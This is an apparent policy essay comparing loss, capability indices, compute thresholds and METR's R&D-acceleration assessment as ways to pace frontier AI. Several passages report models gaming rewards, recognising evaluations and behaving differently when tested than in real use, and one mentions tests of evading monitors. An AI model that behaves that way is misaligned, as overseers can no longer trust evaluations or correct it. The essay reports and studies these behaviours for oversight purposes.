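| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

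A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound", because training after pretraining can make a model much more capable.

This is strong evidence against a limit that uses loss alone. But Pachocki had proposed using other measurements too, and had said that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its loss. He could also argue that GPT-4.5 deserved more caution than its score suggests, because a company could have given it the kind of training that produced o3 and perhaps ended up with a model stronger than either. Loss may indicate that potential better than the index, which measures what a model can do now.

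Kaplan's examples also come from a period when loss hardly changed. Zvi points out that OpenAI's pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress had to come from elsewhere. Since early 2026 loss has been falling much faster, and it may be a better guide to recent progress than it was to progress from GPT-4o to o3.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining might lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase points or pursue goals that nobody intended. According to IT之家, Anthropic's automated tests found less misbehaviour in models with larger pretraining, with scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. If size is the reason, a limit that pushed companies towards smaller models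 with heavier reinforcement learning could make AI less safe. Kaplan cautions that larger models are also better at noticing tests, which makes the trend harder to interpret. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic is also concerned companies could use the time before the next limit to find better ways of training.

Instead of a single limit, Kaplan proposes combining several measures:

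- a score for the finished model, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index
- direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it
- a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research
- independent auditors who work inside the companies and can check models that outsiders can't use

Faisal also supports a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one. He links this to a proposal by Amodei, under which companies would wait a set number of days after training. The delay is easy to measure, but someone still has to decide which models advance the frontier. Unless a model beat its predecessors in every domain, the companies would need to agree on how to weigh its strengths against its weaknesses.

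### Twice as fast on well-specified tasks

METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows what one of Kaplan's proposed measures looks like in practice. From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It saw scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient the company's training methods had become, staff surveys, and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed staff about 15 times.

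Anthropic turned down a few requests and could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speedup could help other companies go faster.

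Much of the remaining evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the capability index. Zvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on the evidence that Anthropic removed, METR judges more broadly that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. One year would bring about 16 months' worth of progress at 1.3 times the old rate, and three years' worth at 3 times.

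METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the speedup, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not. In informal surveys, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive. The pace of progress has only doubled, so either the staff overestimated or something else limits research, such as the time experiments take. METR calls the surveys hard to interpret.

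The estimate applies to "well-specified tasks". In its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR warns that it may have overestimated the speedup if it paid too little attention to the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers. It may also have underestimated the speedup, since there are signs that the index sometimes rises more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. A film studio couldn't conclude from the estimate that AI was getting better at production twice as fast as before. This limit matters less for the danger METR was investigating, because programming and running experiments are a large part of AI research.

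### Why two indices can disagree

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the speedup on its index to April 2024, when the best score began growing 90% faster, whereas METR compares the periods before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's index. The two increases can't be multiplied to conclude that progress is now nearly four times as fast as in 2023, because the indices follow different models on different tests.

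Epoch AI tracks the best score from any company, while METR was looking only at Anthropic. The best score on Epoch AI's index had already been rising by about 14 points a year. A company that went from 8 points a year to 15 would almost double its own pace but only slightly exceed that rate. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

METR could also include models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change in the rate. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Internal models belong in any assessment of what a company can do, but they can make recent progress look too steep if the data for earlier years contain mostly models released months after the company finished them.

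The two indices also use different tests. Anthropic's version covers around 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, according to the online summary *Epoch AI*. Most of its benchmarks, however, are internal. If they favor work that Anthropic cares about, such as programming, Anthropic's models will seem to improve faster when the company concentrates on that work. A score of 149 on one index could correspond to a different score on the other, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both.

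This is a problem for a shared limit. If companies agreed to stop at 170, each would want to know whose index that number referred to. It matters much less for detecting a change of pace within one company, as long as the company doesn't change the index halfway through.

### Tests that fall behind

Two weeks after its assessment, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report on public models' abilities relevant to AI research. Its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

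METR's time horizons are harder to estimate when the tasks are long, because timing people on them is slow. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes new tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. If three people each did 50 tasks that each took a month, or about 160 working hours, METR would have to pay for 24,000 hours, or roughly 12 years of full-time work. Estimating the times instead is much cheaper but adds another source of error.

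The other difficulty is judging work that has no checkable answer. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are more like choosing a script than most of METR's earlier tasks. The results fit the view that models are weakest where nobody can check an answer quickly.

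Agents seem to succeed less often in real work than benchmark results imply. *Research acceleration* estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon had been about 11 hours, which would imply success on well over half of tasks that short. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in messy real work, and that the gap is growing. Naam may be right that the gap is large, but researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they may hand over harder ones as the agents improve, so a slow rise in the success rate could hide faster progress. OpenAI's figure for two-to-four-hour tasks had also doubled between March and October.

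### Counting operations

Lawmakers have mostly relied on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is much easier to define than intelligence. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and lets the European Commission designate models below that threshold as well.

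Before training starts, a company knows roughly how many operations it will use, so a compute threshold can apply before there is a model to test. California also counts the operations used in reinforcement learning, which loss does not reflect.

But in December Kaplan and McCandlish revealed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Some took far fewer. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that McCandlish thinks a threshold of 10^26 would miss some highly capable models. He said the rules had already failed to cover a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, because they relied on that threshold. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10^25.

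The lower threshold would cover more models, but not for long. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, training methods become three times as efficient. A model that took 10^26 operations one year would take about 3.3 × 10^25 the next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. Dividing the threshold by ten would therefore make up for only about two years of better methods, or less if AI speeds up the search for them. A regulator who watched only compute would also have missed Anthropic's acceleration, because METR found that training compute didn't cause it.

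This makes compute a poor measure of how capable a model is, but lawmakers can still use it to decide which developers have to publish safety plans and run tests. Setting the threshold too low wouldn't do much damage, since the tests would show that many of the models it covered were harmless.

### What happens when the number matters

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. If a studio pays a producer for finishing under budget, she may cut scenes the film needs, and finishing under budget will no longer show how well she manages a production.

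AI companies usually want their models to look strong, but a limit would give them a reason to make strong models look weak. Kaplan warned that loss would be easy to manipulate, IT之家 reports. If a company knew that the test used a certain kind of code, it could leave similar code out of pretraining and teach it to the model later. The pretrained model's loss on the test would be higher, but the finished model might be just as good. A company could also start with a smaller pretrained model and do more reinforcement learning. This would be honest but would still weaken the link between loss and ability.

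Kaplan's preferred index has the same weakness. A company near a limit could put less effort into getting a good result out of its model, or choose benchmarks on which the model did badly. Independent auditors with secret tests would help with both the index and loss. Manipulating several measures at once would be harder, because a change that improves one may make another worse. For example, moving effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning keeps loss high but raises the model's score on the index.

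Models can distort results as well. In METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used AI agents to examine 19 tests of behaviour and 36 tests of ability. Recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looks fake or offers an obvious temptation. Such a model might behave well only when it recognises a test of behaviour.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often consider what a test might be looking for. These models respected warnings less often in tests than in similar real use. For example, a model that thought it was being tested for persistence might ignore a warning that it would obey in real use. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so OpenAI could use the test results to rank models, even though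 the results were a poor estimate of how often each model would misbehave.

Measuring loss probably gives a model less opportunity to behave differently when it is being tested, since testers read the probabilities directly from the pretrained model, before it has learned to act as an assistant. But Pachocki expects models to become more aware of both tests and training, and nobody can be sure that this awareness will never affect how they predict text.

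### Warning, pacing and judging one danger

Much of the disagreement between Pachocki and Kaplan is about which measure to use for which purpose. Someone might use a measure to warn that AI is changing faster than expected, to limit how quickly companies proceed, or to judge whether a particular model could do a particular kind of harm.

| Measure | When people know the result | What it is most useful for | Main gap |
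|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Deciding which developers have duties | Better training methods |
| Pretraining loss | During training | Warning, and part of a pacing limit | Reinforcement learning |
| Capability index | After training | Warning, and part of a pacing limit | Work with no checkable answer |
| AI's contribution to AI research | Continuously | Warning of an acceleration | Outsiders can't easily check it |
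| Tests of one dangerous ability | After training | Judging that danger | Dangers nobody has thought of |

Almost any broad measure can provide a warning, perhaps even revenue, because a false alarm leads to little more than an investigation. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Customers pay for useful work in any domain, including film, so revenue covers some of what benchmarks miss. But revenue growth can also speed up for reasons other than faster AI progress. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI's 3- to 4-fold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's growth rate changes. Watching several unrelated measures, and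 investigating when more than one jumps, is therefore safer.

Pacing is more demanding, since a mistake could stop the wrong model or let a dangerous one through. Companies could use both Pachocki's measure and Kaplan's, and require a review whenever a model crossed a threshold on either one. If the thresholds were a loss below 0.89 and an index score above 145, GPT-4.5 would have crossed the first and o3 the second, while GPT-4o and o1 would have crossed neither. I chose these thresholds after seeing the results, which makes the rule look better than it would be in practice.

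The two lines would also apply at different times. A company can track loss during training and stop if loss reaches its line, but it can't get an index score until the model exists. So the index would be more useful for deciding whether staff may use the model or whether the company may start on the next one.

Neither number is much use for judging a specific danger, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both can be true, because a warning threshold should be crossed before the danger arrives.

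In an earlier review, in May, METR criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because its own tests and the lack of public reports suggested that the model couldn't automate research in any key field. This kind of evidence won't be available once models can do such research, and testers will then have to show that a model which could cause a catastrophe won't.
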